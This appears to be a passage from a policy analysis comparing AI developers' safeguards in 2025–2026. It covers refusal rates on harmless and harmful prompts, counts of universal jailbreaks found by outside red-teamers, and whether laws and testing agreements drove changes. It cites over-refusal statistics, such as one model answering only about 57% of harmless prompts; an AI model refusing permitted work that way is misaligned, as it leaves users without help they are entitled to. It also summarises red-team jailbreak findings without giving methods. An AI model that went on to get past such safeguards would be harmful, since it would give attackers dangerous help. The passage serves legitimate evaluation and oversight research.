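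The leaders still had to make their filters less burdensome for ordinary users. Even after its improvement in early November, Claude Opus 5.5 answered only about 57% of SecureBio's harmless prompts. Grok 4.7 answered nearly all of them, so Anthropic was behind on this measure.

The wider field remained far behind on direct refusals. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives a new model, Beam, a refusal rate of 64.6% on BioTIER, the second highest of the 13 models compared. The comparison can't have included many of the best-protected systems, since Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 both scored much higher in SecureBio's tests that autumn.

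It is harder to tell whether the gap between developers in resisting attacks narrowed or widened. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for two successive generations of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so its test can't show whether those models improved. The UK AI Security Institute found a fortyfold difference between two systems released six months apart, which suggests that leading systems can improve very quickly.

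A lagging developer can improve a lot and still fall further behind. Suppose a jailbreak takes 10 minutes on the leader's model and 1 minute on the laggard's. A year later, it takes 400 minutes on the leader's model and 10 minutes on the laggard's. The laggard's model now takes ten times as long to break as it did before, but the leader's takes 40 times as long as the laggard's, up from 10 times.

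SpaceXAI clearly improved Grok's safeguards in biology between versions 4.3 and 4.5. But the number of universal jailbreaks stayed about the same or rose for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks, so Grok can't have closed the gap with the leading developers in these domains between those versions unless the leaders' safeguards got worse.

Leading developers sometimes get worse. With its biology classifiers off, the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused much less than OpenAI's previous models. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October 2026 and received updated versions of the model on 6 November, before the public release. OpenAI stayed ahead partly because SecureBio checked the model and OpenAI acted within a week.

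Biology also gives a rough estimate of how far behind the lagging developers were. Anthropic introduced its real-time classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, and FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok or Gemini in the summer of 2026. If these achievements are comparable, the two lagging developers took just over a year to catch up. FAR.AI's graders missed many successful attacks in biology, so the true delay could be longer.

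### Laws, testing agreements and the White House accord

Several outside events might explain the improvements. The table sets each one beside nearby changes in documents or safeguards.

| Event | Nearby change | Evidence that one caused the other |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties take effect alongside a code of practice, August 2025 | xAI's final framework and first model card that month; a stronger Grok filter in November | Timing only |
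| SB 53 takes effect, 1 January 2026 | xAI's new framework, two days earlier | xAI's own statement that the framework complies with the law |
| CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Better biology results for Grok by July; more refusals from Gemini 3.1 Pro by about the same time | Timing only; Gemini's change may have come first |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard, 29 July 2026 | Better figures for Grok 4.6 on 12 August | Timing only |
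| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Gemini 4 in November; fewer refusals from Grok 4.7 in October and November | Timing only; Grok moved in the wrong direction |

xAI's statement about SB 53 is the only direct evidence in the table, and it concerns a document. Marshall and colleagues think EU duties have increased the pressure on developers to formalise their risk analysis, which again would affect documents first. xAI did say it would sign the safety chapter of the European code, but that isn't evidence that the code led it to build a better filter.

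Meta gives a different reason for its safeguards. It says it added them because its tests before launch suggested that Muse Spark probably posed a "high risk" in chemistry and biology. When it introduced its new framework in April 2026, Meta also said it wanted protections to "keep pace" with capability. These statements support the capability view, and the order of events fits them. But a company has a reason to credit its own judgement instead of a regulator, and Meta's framework made the launch conditional on reducing the risk.

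The CAISI agreements could have helped Grok and Gemini, since testers can find weaknesses before attackers do, but no tester's account connects CAISI to the changes in either. xAI had already given outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20, whose card appeared a month before the agreements. The Grok 4.5 card, published two months after them, describes no outside safety testing. OpenAI's quick repair of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how testing can lead to a better safeguard, and the evidence for the link in that case is the tester's own account.

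Grok 4.6 was released two weeks after FAR.AI launched its leaderboard (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*). That is too short to build robust safeguards but long enough to block some known attacks, as xAI showed in July 2025 when it added filters within days. FAR.AI shared full transcripts privately with the affected companies, so SpaceXAI may have had a little more time. In its September post on biosecurity, the company says safeguards must evolve as models become more capable. The post doesn't mention the leaderboard, the CAISI agreements or any law.

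The accord is too recent to judge. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot is among the six companies. SecureBio's results suggest that a filter on Grok 4.7 was loosened after release. An auditor could detect a change like that only if the audit covers the safeguards customers get and continues after launch.
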